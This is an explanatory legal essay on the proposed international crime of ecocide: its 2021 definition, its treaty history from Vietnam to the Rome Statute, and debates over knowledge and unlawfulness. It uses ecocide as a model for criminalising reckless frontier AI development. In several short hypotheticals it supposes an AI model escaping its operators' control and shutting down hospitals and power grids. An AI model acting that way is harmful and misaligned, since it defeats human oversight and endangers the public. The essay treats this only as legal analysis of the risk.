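# Ecocide as a model for an international crime of creating catastrophic AI risk

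## What is ecocide, and why compare it with dangerous AI development?

Ecocide is a proposed international crime of knowingly putting the natural environment in grave danger. In late 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation, which campaigns for ecocide to become an international crime, convened a panel of twelve lawyers to define it. In June 2021 the panel defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge that there is a substantial likelihood" that those acts will cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". The foundation published the definition and the panel's commentary in *Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021). The word combines the Greek *oikos*, house or home, with the ending of "genocide", a term that the Polish jurist Rafael Lemkin coined in 1944.

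No international court can yet try anyone for ecocide. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed in September 2024 that the International Criminal Court (ICC) should have that power, and the news site Global Voices (2026) reported in November 2026 that the proposal was still formally pending. No international crime of reckless AI development exists, although people have proposed broader crimes of endangering humanity. Ecocide is useful for thinking about an AI crime because its drafters have already had to work out how the law might punish people for a disaster that has not happened.

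The definition of ecocide is unusual because it requires a person to know of the danger but does not require any damage to occur. Suppose a mining executive has her company keep filling a waste reservoir after its engineers warn her that the dam will probably burst into a river that supplies drinking water to two countries. If her conduct is unlawful, or reckless enough to count as wanton, she has committed the crime even if the dam holds for another fifty years. But an executive who knew of no such danger has not committed ecocide, even if his dam bursts and kills the river.

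### The court and its four crimes

The ICC is a permanent court in The Hague, governed by the Rome Statute, a treaty adopted at a diplomatic conference in 1998. It can try crimes committed on or after 1 July 2002. Countries that have joined the treaty are called states parties. Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) lists 125, based on the official treaty register, while Global Voices lists 123. The United States, China and India have not joined.

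The ICC's *The crimes* describes the four crimes the court can prosecute. Genocide is killing, or one of a few other acts, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture when they form part of a large-scale attack on civilians. War crimes are grave breaches of the rules of armed conflict, such as attacking hospitals or using child soldiers. Aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state, and only people who can direct a state's political or military action can commit it. A company that poisons a river in peacetime, or builds an AI system it has reason to think is dangerous, would normally fall outside all four, because it does not intend to destroy a group, it is not attacking civilians, and there is no war.

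Under Article 22 of the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998), judges must read the definition of each crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. A prosecutor therefore could not rely on the argument that wrecking an ecosystem, or gambling with an AI system, resembles a crime already on the list, and states would have to amend the treaty.

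The court tries only individuals. It cannot try a company, but it can try the company's chief executive. It can also try a head of state, because official position gives no exemption. A convicted person faces up to thirty years in prison, or life in exceptional cases. The court has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects and hand them over. It is also under heavy political pressure. The United States had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, and on 9 October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the whole court, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). Libnanews reports that a temporary American licence allows routine payments, including states' contributions and staff salaries, until 7 April 2027.

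The ICC acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so, a rule that lawyers call complementarity. The Coalition for the ICC's *National prosecutions and complementarity* describes it as a court of last resort. Under Article 17 of the Statute, a state is unwilling if it holds proceedings in order to shield the suspect, delays them without justification, or conducts them without independence in a way that shows no real intent to bring the person to justice. A state is unable if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence. The court must also turn away cases that are not grave enough. National prosecutors would therefore probably do much of the work of enforcing a new crime, using national versions of the offence.

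An international crime also differs from a state's breach of a treaty because the people who made the decisions can be prosecuted, which explains much of ecocide's appeal to its supporters. If a government breaks a treaty on cross-border pollution by letting its factories pollute a neighbouring country's water, the state is responsible. The neighbour can protest, negotiate, demand compensation or perhaps sue in the International Court of Justice, a separate court that settles legal disputes between countries, but nobody goes to prison. Supporters of the amendment want to be able to charge the executives of large polluting companies as well as heads of state, according to Global Voices. The same events can lead to both kinds of case, because under Article 25 of the Statute an individual's criminal responsibility does not affect the state's responsibility.

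### Punishing the danger or punishing the harm

An endangerment crime is complete as soon as someone creates a prohibited danger, while a result crime requires the harm to have happened. Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988* contains both. Section 2 makes it an offence to drive dangerously on a public road, even if nobody is hurt. Section 1 creates a separate offence of causing death by dangerous driving, which applies only if someone dies.

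The driving may be identical whether or not someone dies. In *Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes in England and Wales, tells its lawyers that a death does not by itself turn careless driving into dangerous driving. They must judge the driver's error by its nature, not its consequences. If someone died, they must also prove that the driving caused the death, which means showing that the victim would have lived but for the driving, that the driving was more than a trivial cause, and that the link was not too remote.

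A prosecutor who only has to prove danger can skip that last step, which helps a lot in environmental cases. Legal claims over pollution usually need a specific injured person or damaged property, according to Global Voices, and most civil suits against fossil fuel companies have failed. When many polluters contribute to a slow and diffuse harm, it may be nearly impossible to prove whose emissions caused which damage.

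There is also a moral argument for endangerment crimes. In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, the philosopher of criminal law R. A. Duff considers two drivers who attempt the same risky manoeuvre and are equally at fault. One kills somebody and the other does not, and the difference may be pure luck. If punishment should depend on wrongdoing, it is hard to see why luck should decide whether a person is a criminal at all. Duff still thinks a death can justify a modestly heavier sentence, though the difference should be much smaller than the one he found in English law.

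He also separates endangerment from attack, a distinction that applies directly to polluters and AI companies. An attacker intends harm, so the attack fails if no harm results. Someone who endangers others creates the risk as a side effect of doing something else, such as driving fast to get to a meeting, and can be sincerely relieved when nothing goes wrong. Most of what people call ecocide is endangerment in this sense, and any harm that results makes an existing wrong worse. The 2021 definition fits this account, although it has no separate, graver offence for cases where the damage occurs. Presumably judges would take the damage into account in sentencing.

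Ecocide is harder to prove than dangerous driving in one respect. A driver is guilty if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful driver, whether or not he noticed it. Under the 2021 definition of ecocide, the accused must have known of the substantial likelihood of damage, so even foolish ignorance would be a defence.

The panel was keen to show that ecocide had precedents in international law. The closest is the war crime in Article 8 of the Statute of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to nature, out of all proportion to the military advantage. The prosecutor need not show that the damage followed. Stop Ecocide Foundation's commentary also cites genocide, since the group need not actually perish. This precedent is weaker, because a person who commits genocide aims to destroy the group and has usually killed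 or injured some of its members already, whereas an executive who hopes that a dam will hold has no such aim. The war crime is the better model, but ecocide still goes considerably further by applying the idea to ordinary business rather than armed conflict.

National law has also been cautious here. Duff's *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005) observes that neither English nor American law has a general offence of endangerment to match its general offence of attempt. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state legislatures, comes nearest with a crime of recklessly risking serious physical injury to another person. English law punishes only particular ways of creating danger, such as dangerous driving. Legislators have mostly made rules for individual activities that they judged dangerous enough to need them. Supporters of a crime of dangerous AI development would be asking them to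 do the same for AI, but before the first disaster.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that build them. People calling for a new crime fear that one of these companies will knowingly take a serious risk with a model that then helps somebody make a biological weapon or escapes its operators' control.

An AI catastrophe, like the gravest environmental damage, might well cross borders, and some of the harm could never be undone. The 2021 definition of ecocide already has legal terms for both features, since damage can count as widespread if it crosses state boundaries and as long-term if it is irreversible. Harm that crosses borders also weakens the case for leaving the matter to the AI company's home state, which collects much of the profit and bears only part of the risk.

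Oil companies and AI companies also have similar motives. In pursuing revenue or a lead over their competitors, both accept the risk of a disaster they do not want. Crimes that require hostile intent, such as genocide, therefore do not fit either case.

Ecocide and dangerous AI development are probably most alike in that punishment after the harm comes too late. If the law waits until a species has died out or an aquifer is beyond cleaning, punishment may satisfy a sense of justice, but it restores nothing. The panel addressed this problem in its definition of long-term damage, which is damage that nature cannot repair within a reasonable period. The commentary adds that a prosecutor need not wait for that period to end before bringing a case. The argument is stronger for AI because, in the worst scenarios that people discuss, there might be no working court left to hold the trial. A result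 crime, which requires the harm to have occurred, could then deter nobody willing to take the chance.

There are serious differences, however, and the most important is that the risk from AI is harder to prove. The environment is physical, and people can measure it. The panel defined it as the earth, including its living things, ice, rock, water and air, together with outer space. Earlier treaty-makers tried to define "widespread" damage in square kilometres, though the panel thought their thresholds were too high. Spills and deforestation have happened many times, so an expert witness can say what usually follows. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and informed people disagree about whether the danger is remote or likely.

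That disagreement would matter in court. An ICC prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was a substantial likelihood of something that has never happened, and that the accused knew of it. The defence could call respected scientists who think the risk is tiny, and the accused could say that he believed them. Endangerment crimes work well for driving because almost everyone recognises dangerous driving. The reason not to wait for harm is stronger for AI, but people agree much less about what is dangerous. A prosecution might still succeed in some cases. A developer who released a model without safeguards, after their own tests had shown that it could do something catastrophic, would find it hard to plead ignorance.

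The other large difference is how much law already exists. One way to commit ecocide is through "unlawful" acts, and the panel could draw on decades of environmental rules to define these. It considered counting only breaches of international law, but included national law because environmental treaties contain relatively few absolute prohibitions and leave most of the protection to national statutes, of which there are many. AI law is newer and much less extensive, and a developer might take an appalling risk without breaking any of it. An AI crime with the same structure would then have to rely mostly on the word "wanton", which would require judges to weigh a disputed danger against benefits that are also partly forecasts.

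An AI crime might be easier to apply than ecocide in one practical respect, because a prosecutor would have a fair idea whose decisions to examine. Climate damage, the harm that most worries the Pacific states behind the amendment, comes from a great many emitters over many years. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, and a few identifiable people in each decide whether to train it and whether to release it. However, most of those people work in the United States or China, and neither country has joined the Rome Statute.

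## How did ecocide go from the Vietnam War to being left out of the Rome Statute?

Arthur Galston, a plant biologist at Yale, coined the word "ecocide" in 1970 to protest against the American use of herbicides in Vietnam. Between 1961 and 1971 the US Air Force sprayed about 20 million gallons of Agent Orange and other defoliants over six million acres. About 90% of it went on forests, to strip away the leaves that hid the Viet Cong. The air force also sprayed crops to deprive them of food. The spraying hit more than a fifth of South Vietnam's forests at least once.

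Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, brought the word "ecocide" to a much larger audience in 1972, when he used it about the Vietnam War in his speech to the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm. A year later Richard Falk, an international lawyer at Princeton, published a draft convention on ecocide. He modelled it on the 1948 Genocide Convention and kept its requirement of intent, in this case the intent to destroy or disrupt a human ecosystem.

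The ecologist Arthur Westing disagreed about intent, arguing that it was "essentially irrelevant" and might be impossible to establish unless the accused admitted it. His point is stronger for industry than for war, because the air force meant to kill the trees, while polluters seldom intend the damage they cause. Lawyers were still arguing about intent 25 years later.

### Two treaties with almost the same words

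Governments responded to the Vietnam War with two treaties, neither of which created a crime. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 (ENMOD) forbids states to attack one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes, such as making rain to flood an enemy's roads, where the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, forbids methods of warfare that "are intended, or may be expected" to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to nature.

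Because ENMOD joins its three criteria with "or" and the Protocol joins them with "and", one kind of effect is enough to breach ENMOD, while the Protocol requires all three. ENMOD's negotiators took "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season, but several of the Protocol's negotiators measured "long-term" in decades. An army that made rain to flood a thousand square kilometres of enemy farmland for six months would breach ENMOD, but probably not the Protocol's rule on the environment, because the land would soon recover.

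Neither text makes individuals criminally liable for environmental damage. ENMOD binds only states, and the Protocol's list of grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute, leaves out environmental damage. Opponents of an environmental crime later emphasized that omission.

The next proposal came in 1985, when Benjamin Whitaker, a British rapporteur, told a UN human rights sub-commission that some of its members wanted to widen the definition of genocide to include ecocide. They meant environmental harm that threatened the existence of whole populations, for example through nuclear explosions, serious pollution or the destruction of rainforest. Unlike Falk, they would have punished criminal negligence as well as deliberate harm. Whitaker suggested further study, and perhaps an optional protocol if members could not agree. The idea had little effect, probably because careless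 polluters lack the intent that genocide requires.

### Article 26 and the word "wilful"

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts international law, came much closer to creating a peacetime crime. It had been working on and off since the late 1940s on a code of "crimes against the peace and security of mankind". In 1991 it provisionally adopted a draft with twelve crimes. The last, Article 26, covered "wilful and severe damage to the environment". An individual would have been guilty if he "wilfully causes or orders the causing of" damage to the natural environment that was "widespread, long-term and severe". The draft left the penalty blank.

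The International Law Commission's final code, the *Draft Code of Crimes Against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996), has no Article 26. Its crimes are in Articles 16 to 20. Article 26 is sometimes mistakenly dated to that year.

The 1991 article applied in peace as well as war, and the prosecutor did not have to show that any human being had suffered. However, it covered only people who had wilfully caused actual damage, and the damage had to be widespread, long-term and severe, all three together, as in the Protocol. The mining executive who ignored her engineers' warnings could have argued in her defence that she never wanted the dam to burst, and she would have committed no crime if it had held.

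Nineteen countries supported Article 26 in the legal committee of the UN General Assembly, while the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it. These three countries certainly had influence, but the Commission's records show that many of its members, who sit as independent experts, had doubts of their own. Popular accounts often attribute the article's defeat to the three countries.

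Doudou Thiam, the Senegalese lawyer in charge of the draft, recommended dropping the article. Members who agreed with him in 1995 said that environmental damage did not meet the standard for a crime against the peace and security of mankind. Opponents also argued that the worst cases would count as aggression, war crimes or terrorism anyway. Supporters of the article pointed to the pollution of entire rivers and the dumping of radioactive waste in poor countries. They also raised the possibility that terrorists would acquire the knowledge and materials to do as much environmental damage as the Second World War, a fear similar to one people now have about AI models.

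The Commission decided to concentrate on the four crimes that had general support, the same four that the ICC can try today. It asked a working group to look at the environment again the following year.

### The votes of May 1996

Christian Tomuschat, a German member who had written a paper on environmental crimes, presented the working group's proposals on 17 May 1996. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2430th meeting* (1996), the group proposed that the Commission either treat grave environmental damage as both a war crime and a crime against humanity or keep a separate Article 26.

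Every version added a condition that the damage be so great that "the health or survival of a population will be gravely prejudiced". Tomuschat explained that the code was supposed to protect human beings, and that the condition referred to an entire population. The group presumably hoped to reassure sceptics, but the condition annoyed people who wanted the crime in the code. Derek Bowett, the British member, pointed out that Iraq's destruction of Kuwaiti oil wells would not qualify, because it had not really threatened a population's survival. He added that damage in a country as large as China or the United States could hardly ever threaten everyone who lived there.

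James Crawford of Australia suggested that the oil wells might count as a failed attempt, because the consequences were less serious than feared. An endangerment crime would have made this argument unnecessary, but all the peacetime proposals still required somebody to cause the damage.

The working group also kept the word "wilfully", which Tomuschat said excluded recklessness and negligence. Thiam warned that a strict test would leave very little to punish, because defendants would always say they had only been negligent. Crawford found the word ambiguous. Robert Rosenstock, the American member, opposed the whole project but insisted that any article cover only intentional crimes.

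The war crime that the group drafted had a looser test, taken from the Protocol, which covered methods of warfare that "may be expected" to cause the damage. A general could therefore be guilty of destruction he should have foreseen, while a factory owner would be guilty only of destruction he intended. An AI executive who released a dangerous model, hoping it would do no harm, would also have escaped liability. Requiring intent was probably the worst drafting choice for a crime aimed at companies.

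The sceptics' main complaint was that a peacetime crime had no basis in existing law. Alain Pellet, the French member, said that national legislation did not treat environmental offences as serious crimes, and that nobody had shown that states regarded them as international crimes. He accused the working group of a "quadruple back flip" in getting from national law to an international crime. Václav Mikulka thought that a peacetime crime was hypothetical, and that the Commission might as well add genetic mutations to its list. Mohamed Bennouna worried about the threshold, since every country constantly damages its environment.

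Crawford answered that sufficiently serious conduct belonged in the code regardless of national law, and that developing the law was part of the Commission's job. Alberto Szekely of Mexico said that criminal law exists to deter terrible acts, so it was not unrealistic to anticipate them. Szekely had the better argument in principle, but it did not settle the matter in 1996. Supporters of an AI crime would find it harder to make that argument because they have no past catastrophe to point to.

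The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2431st meeting* (1996) gives the results of the votes on 21 May. Members agreed by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, to send the war crime proposal to the committee that would finish the text. The proposal for a crime against humanity failed on a 9 to 9 tie, with 2 abstentions. Szekely asked for a vote on the separate article, but none was held because the chairman had already set that option aside in response to strong objections.

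One more vote would therefore have kept a peacetime crime under discussion, although the drafting committee might still have rejected it. The timing also hurt the proposal, because the Commission was trying to finish a code it had been discussing for decades, and several members complained that they had been given a difficult subject at the last minute.

In May 2024, a commission of the International Union for Conservation of Nature returned to the option that had tied, proposing that environmental destruction be added to a planned treaty on crimes against humanity (American Branch of the International Law Association [ABILA], 2025). The proposed text covers "widespread, long-lasting, or severe" destruction used as a means of harming civilians. As in ENMOD, any one of the three conditions is enough, but the crime still requires a link to human victims.

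### What survived in the Rome Statute

The Commission's final code made environmental damage a crime only in armed conflict, and only if the attacker intended the damage, it occurred, and it gravely harmed the population's health or survival. Governments negotiated the Rome Statute separately over the next two years. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies global trends, reports that these governments paid very little attention to environmental crimes. So a peacetime crime had effectively dropped out before the Rome conference began.

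The Rome Statute explicitly protects the environment only in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), a war crime that the 2021 panel later cited as a precedent. The clause covers intentionally launching an attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian property, or "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The harm must be "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The table compares the clause with its predecessors.

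| Text | State of mind | Damage required | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD, 1976 (binds states) | Deliberate hostile use of nature | Widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, as a means of harming another member state | Any hostile use |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 (not a grave breach) | Intended or to be expected | Widespread, long-term and severe | International armed conflict |
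| Draft Article 26, 1991 | Wilful | Widespread, long-term and severe | War and peace |
| Proposed crime against humanity, 1996 | Wilful, excluding recklessness | The same, with grave harm to a population's health or survival | War and peace |
| War crime in the final code, 1996 | Intent | The same, with grave harm to the population | Armed conflict |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | Knowledge that the attack will cause the damage | Widespread, long-term and severe, and clearly excessive; need not occur | International armed conflict |

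The Rome negotiators improved on the Commission's work in two ways that matter for an AI crime. A prosecutor can rely on what the attacker knew, without proving that he wanted to harm the environment, and the damage does not have to occur. The negotiators also removed the condition about a population's health or survival.

The clause is still very hard to use. It does not apply to civil wars, and the damage must be widespread, long-term and severe all at once. Kuwait's oil fires were plainly severe, but firefighters had put them out by the end of 1991, so a defence lawyer could argue that the damage was not long-term. Even the spraying of Vietnam would be a difficult case, because a prosecutor would have to show that commanders knew how long the damage would last and that it was clearly excessive compared with the advantage of exposing a hidden enemy.

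Prosecutors ignored the environmental part of the clause for many years, and no one has been convicted under it at the ICC. In 2024, the court's judges cited the clause in arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but those charges concern harm to civilians and their property. Ukraine itself has investigated more than 200 alleged war crimes against the environment. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 has renewed lawyers' interest in the clause.

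Requiring damage to be severe, widespread and long-term would also be a poor choice for an AI crime. Suppose a model that has escaped its operators' control shuts down hospitals and power stations across a continent for three months. The harm would be severe and widespread, but it might not count as long-term, in which case the people who released the model would go free. The 2021 panel did not require all three for ecocide.

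## What must a prosecutor prove under the 2021 definition?

The panel drafted ecocide as a new Article 8 *ter* of the Rome Statute, to follow the articles on war crimes and aggression. A prosecutor would have to prove four things beyond reasonable doubt:

- the accused did something, or failed to do something;
- this conduct was substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment;
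- the accused knew of that likelihood;
- the conduct was unlawful or wanton.

The prosecutor does not have to prove that any damage occurred, or that any human being would have suffered from it. In *Could Ecocide Become a New International Crime?*, a late 2024 Just Security podcast, Kate Mackintosh, one of the panel's two deputy chairs, described the absence of a human victim as perhaps the crime's main contribution. The war crime in Article 8 already covers damage to nature alone, but none of the ICC's crimes does so in peacetime.

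### Acts, omissions and the missing list

According to the Stop Ecocide Foundation's commentary, the panel understood "acts" to include omissions, and also a series of small acts or omissions that add up. A factory manager who releases a little mercury every night for ten years could therefore be guilty, even if no single night's release did much harm. So could a manager who never repairs a leaking tank. The panel did not explain whether a prosecutor could also add together the acts of different people, which would matter a great deal for climate damage.

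However, only the commentary mentions omissions. The proposed article refers to "acts", and ICC judges must read definitions strictly, so a defence lawyer could argue that failing to repair a tank is not an act. States could solve this by changing "acts" to "acts or omissions".

Rachel Killean, who teaches law at the University of Sydney, argues in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?* that many of the worst cases of environmental destruction come from failures to prevent foreseeable harm. A company might not install known pollution controls, for example, or a bank might not check the environmental risks of its loans. International criminal law has little experience of punishing such failures. Killean wants the drafters to spell out who has a duty to prevent the harm, how foreseeable it must be, and what power the accused must have had to stop it.

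The panel borrowed the layout of the Statute's article on crimes against humanity but left out its list of forbidden acts. In *Ecocide as a fifth international crime* (2023), panel member Christina Voigt included the "general and abstract definition" among the choices the panel made.

Darryl Robinson explains in *Your Guide to Ecocide* (2021) why a list of acts would not be enough to define the crime. Robinson, a Canadian law professor who had helped draft crimes for the ICC, expected to find flat prohibitions in environmental treaties that he could turn into crimes, as earlier drafters had done with the laws of war, but he found very few. The Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, tells states to "duly take into account" serious effects on wildlife but does not forbid anyone to cause them. A list would therefore consist of acts that are often harmful, such as clearing forest, and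 the definition would still need a way to separate the criminal cases from the acceptable ones.

Killean suggests combining a general definition with examples and a residual category for new kinds of harm. This seems better than the panel's version because the examples would give a mine operator or a prosecutor some idea of what the drafters meant, and the general definition would still cover disasters nobody had thought to list.

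### How bad the expected damage must be

The expected damage must be severe and either widespread or long-term. This falls between ENMOD, where any one of the three conditions is enough, and the existing war crime, which requires all three. The panel thought ENMOD's threshold was too low because damage that is not severe should never count as ecocide. A thin film of oil, for example, might spread across half a sea and do little harm. But requiring all three conditions would exclude severe, permanent damage confined to one place, and severe, vast damage that heals within a few years.

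Severe damage means "very serious adverse changes, disruption or harm" to any part of nature, and it can include grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources. The panel took the accepted reading of "severe" in ENMOD, "serious or significant disruption or harm", and made it somewhat stricter. It also added cultural resources, mainly with indigenous peoples in mind. Mackintosh told Just Security that earlier laws protecting cultural property mostly covered only things people had made. Under the panel's wording, a court could consider that a forest was sacred to the people living in it.

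Damage is widespread if it extends beyond a limited geographic area, crosses a state boundary, or affects an entire ecosystem, an entire species or a large number of people. Under ENMOD, "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres, and the background documents to Additional Protocol I refer to thousands. The panel objected that somebody could poison thousands of people in one city without reaching either figure, and that some climatic systems have no definable area. Under the panel's definition, wiping out a fish species that lives only in one small lake would count as widespread damage.

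Damage is long-term if it is irreversible, or if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable period. Because the test is natural recovery, an operator could not escape it by promising to clean up afterwards. The panel let the length of a reasonable period depend on the circumstances. Some flexibility makes sense, since a coral reef and a hayfield recover at very different speeds, but an operator cannot know in advance how many years would be too many. In *Ecocide as the Fifth International Crime* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), law student Ritwik Sharma calls for measurable thresholds instead, including one for the area affected.

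The panel considered leaving "environment" undefined so that its meaning could change with scientific knowledge, but decided that criminal law needed more clarity. Its definition covers almost everything in nature and extends to outer space. It probably does not cover a hospital or an electricity grid, which is one reason an AI crime would need different wording.

Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, reviewed the definition in *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (Opinio Juris, 2021). He did not object to the meanings of "severe", "widespread" and "long-term". He also saw some sense in a lower threshold in peacetime than in war, since armies cannot fight without damaging the environment, but he was unsure that states would accept two different formulas in one treaty.

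Killean cites the scholar Tara Smith, who thought that requiring all three conditions might be right for ecocide but too strict for war. Voigt argued the opposite, that the full test suits military attacks but is too strict for ecocide. Voigt has the better case, because the full test would exclude the permanent destruction of a small but unique ecosystem, which an ecocide law should surely prevent.

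### What the accused must have known

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default mental element for crimes that do not specify their own. The accused must have meant to cause a result or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read that phrase to mean virtual certainty, notably in the case of Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba.

The panel thought the mental element in Article 30 was too narrow for ecocide. If an engineer tells a mine operator that a dam has a 70% chance of failing, the operator is not virtually certain that it will fail, so under Article 30 she could probably keep filling the reservoir without committing a crime. The panel therefore required only awareness of a substantial likelihood of the damage. Mackintosh told Just Security that for many kinds of environmental harm it would be hard to link the conduct to the damage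 with complete certainty.

The phrase "awareness of a substantial likelihood" was already familiar from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It tried Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, for crimes his troops had committed. According to the appeal judgment, the trial judges seemed to reason, in the case of two villages, that he had intentionally taken the risk that crimes would follow from his orders. In July 2004 the appeal judges rejected this kind of reasoning and held that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough (International Crimes Database, *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*). A commander had to be aware of a substantial likelihood that somebody would commit a crime in carrying out the order.

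The judges required awareness of "a higher likelihood of risk", in the passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces, but they did not give a percentage. Neither do the American and English authorities on recklessness that they cited, the Model Penal Code and *R v G*. A substantial likelihood therefore lies somewhere between a bare possibility and a virtual certainty. A 70% chance that a dam will fail would surely be enough, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would presumably not. It is hard to say whether a one-in-five chance would count.

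The definition also sets no period over which to measure the likelihood. A dam with a constant 5% chance of failing each year has about a 64% chance of failing within twenty years. The prosecution would cite the twenty-year figure and the defence the one-year figure. Judges might consider how long the operator intended to use the dam, but the panel gave no guidance on this.

The panel's commentary describes the mental element as "recklessness or *dolus eventualis*", but Erian (2021), in *Can international criminal law protect the environment?*, objects that these are different standards. *Dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law, requires a person to foresee the harm and accept it, whereas recklessness requires only awareness of the risk. If the mine operator reads the engineer's report but persuades herself that the collapse won't happen, she has been reckless, but her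 lawyer could argue that she never accepted the collapse.

The appeal judges in Blaškić held that a commander who gives an order with the required awareness must be regarded as accepting the crime. If ICC judges took the same approach, the operator's private optimism would not help her. But they would not be bound to follow Blaškić, which concerned ordering other people to act rather than running a dangerous project.

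Heller's more serious complaint was that he thought the panel wrote "knowledge" but meant recklessness, and avoided saying so because the governments that negotiated the Rome Statute had overwhelmingly opposed that standard. He predicted that states would see through this, and argued that the panel should have openly sought an exception to Article 30. His own draft replaces "knowledge" with "awareness".

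Robinson points out that Article 30 is only a default rule that applies "unless otherwise provided". Drafters have already departed from it several times, for example on commanders' responsibility for their troops and on the age of child soldiers. He also notes that a person can have knowledge of a risk. The ICC's elements for the war crime of misusing flags and emblems already refer to what "could result" from the conduct.

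This is a good answer to Heller. The mine operator needs to know only that the dam is likely to fail, which is a fact about the dam today, not about the future. This also answers Sharma's claim that the definition is incompatible with Article 30. But Sharma is right to worry that judges used to requiring virtual certainty might read that requirement back into the word "knowledge". States could reduce that danger by saying explicitly that the definition departs from Article 30.

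Earlier campaigners wanted ecocide to be a crime regardless of the accused's state of mind. Polly Higgins, the British lawyer who led the modern campaign until her death in 2019, proposed this standard, known as strict liability, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Mens Rea and the Proposed Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021). She wanted to stop companies from treating environmental harm as part of doing business. Many national pollution offences use strict liability. But Killean considers it hard to justify in a system with such heavy penalties and stigma, and Robinson also thinks it might be too low a standard for a crime of this gravity.

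The panel's compromise leaves a loophole. An executive who makes sure that no engineer's report reaches her could truthfully say that she did not know of the danger. Killean mentions the scholar Matthew Gillett's suggestion that courts could use the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete, to focus on whether the accused knowingly took risks and failed to take preventive measures. This would help prosecute an executive who knew enough to be worried, but not one who had avoided hearing any warnings.

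### Unlawful conduct and the problem of national law

The prosecutor must also prove that the conduct was unlawful or wanton. Knowing that severe damage is likely is not enough, because the panel accepted that some legal, useful and carefully run projects, such as housing and transport links, can do lasting damage. Robinson makes the same point about the big computer manufacturers, which dig up and ship enough material to exceed any sensible threshold.

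Conduct is "wanton" if the expected damage clearly exceeds the expected benefits and the accused recklessly disregarded this. Heller thinks this additional state of mind would be nearly impossible to prove. A prosecutor who can show that the conduct was unlawful does not need to prove that it was wanton.

"Unlawful" covers breaches of national or international law. According to the commentary, the Rome Statute already lets national law affect some crimes against humanity, such as deportation. A national permit does not excuse conduct that international law forbids.

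International criminal lawyers usually dislike this approach because international criminal law is supposed to apply the same rules everywhere. Suppose two companies run identical unsafe dams on opposite sides of a border. One country forbids companies to keep filling a dam that has failed a safety inspection, and the other does not. In the first country, the prosecutor can prove unlawfulness by pointing to the statute. In the second, unless the conduct breaks international law, the prosecutor has to prove that it was wanton, and may well fail. Two equally blameworthy people could get different verdicts because their countries' laws differ.

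Robinson says he was at first hostile to using national law but now defends it. He notes that even the treaty ban on illegal traffic in hazardous waste depends on whether the shipper had a national permit. National rules are also clear, as criminal law requires, since a company either has permission or does not. States should find the approach acceptable because it enforces their own laws. It would also cover much of the worst conduct, given an estimate that 95% of deforestation in Brazil is illegal. He concedes that standards vary between countries but thinks the benefits may outweigh this.

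Robinson is probably right, because the unfairness is smaller than it first appears. A person in a country with weak rules can still be guilty of wanton conduct, so national law can make a prosecution easier but cannot grant immunity. If a government abolished its safety rules to protect a mining company, the company's managers could still be prosecuted.

The definition can also cover too much, a problem that has received less attention, because it does not specify how serious the illegality must be. Suppose a government agency builds a dam that is certain to flood a valley permanently, and its director knowingly starts work a month before the last permit arrives. The conduct was unlawful, the damage is severe and long-term, and she knew about it. On a literal reading she has committed ecocide, even if the dam will bring electricity to millions of people, because the definition does not require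 weighing the benefits once the conduct is unlawful. The commentary's reference to national criminal law "in particular" suggests a solution, which is to count only criminal violations, but the proposed article does not contain this restriction.

Robinson also suggests treating fraud and corruption as a separate basis for guilt. He notes that German law does not consider conduct lawful if the person got permission for it through fraud or bribery. The panel did not include this idea, although it would give companies a strong reason not to lie or bribe to get a dangerous project approved.

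### The dam, before and after it bursts

Suppose now that the mining executive's own engineers report a 70% chance that the waste dam will fail within five years if she keeps filling it. They predict that toxic mud would make the river undrinkable in two countries and leave heavy metals in the riverbed for decades. She reads the report, discusses it with her board, and keeps adding waste. Her operating permit forbids adding waste to an unstable dam.

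| What the prosecutor must prove | While the dam stands | After it bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Act or omission | She keeps adding waste and does not reinforce the wall | The same conduct |
| Severe damage in prospect | The report predicts that the river will become undrinkable | The same prediction, with water samples to support it |
| Widespread or long-term | The river crosses a border, and the metals would remain for decades | The same |
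| Substantial likelihood | The engineers estimate 70% within five years | The same estimate |
| Knowledge | She read the report and discussed it | The same |
| Unlawful or wanton | She is breaching her permit | The same |
| Actual damage | Not required | Not required |

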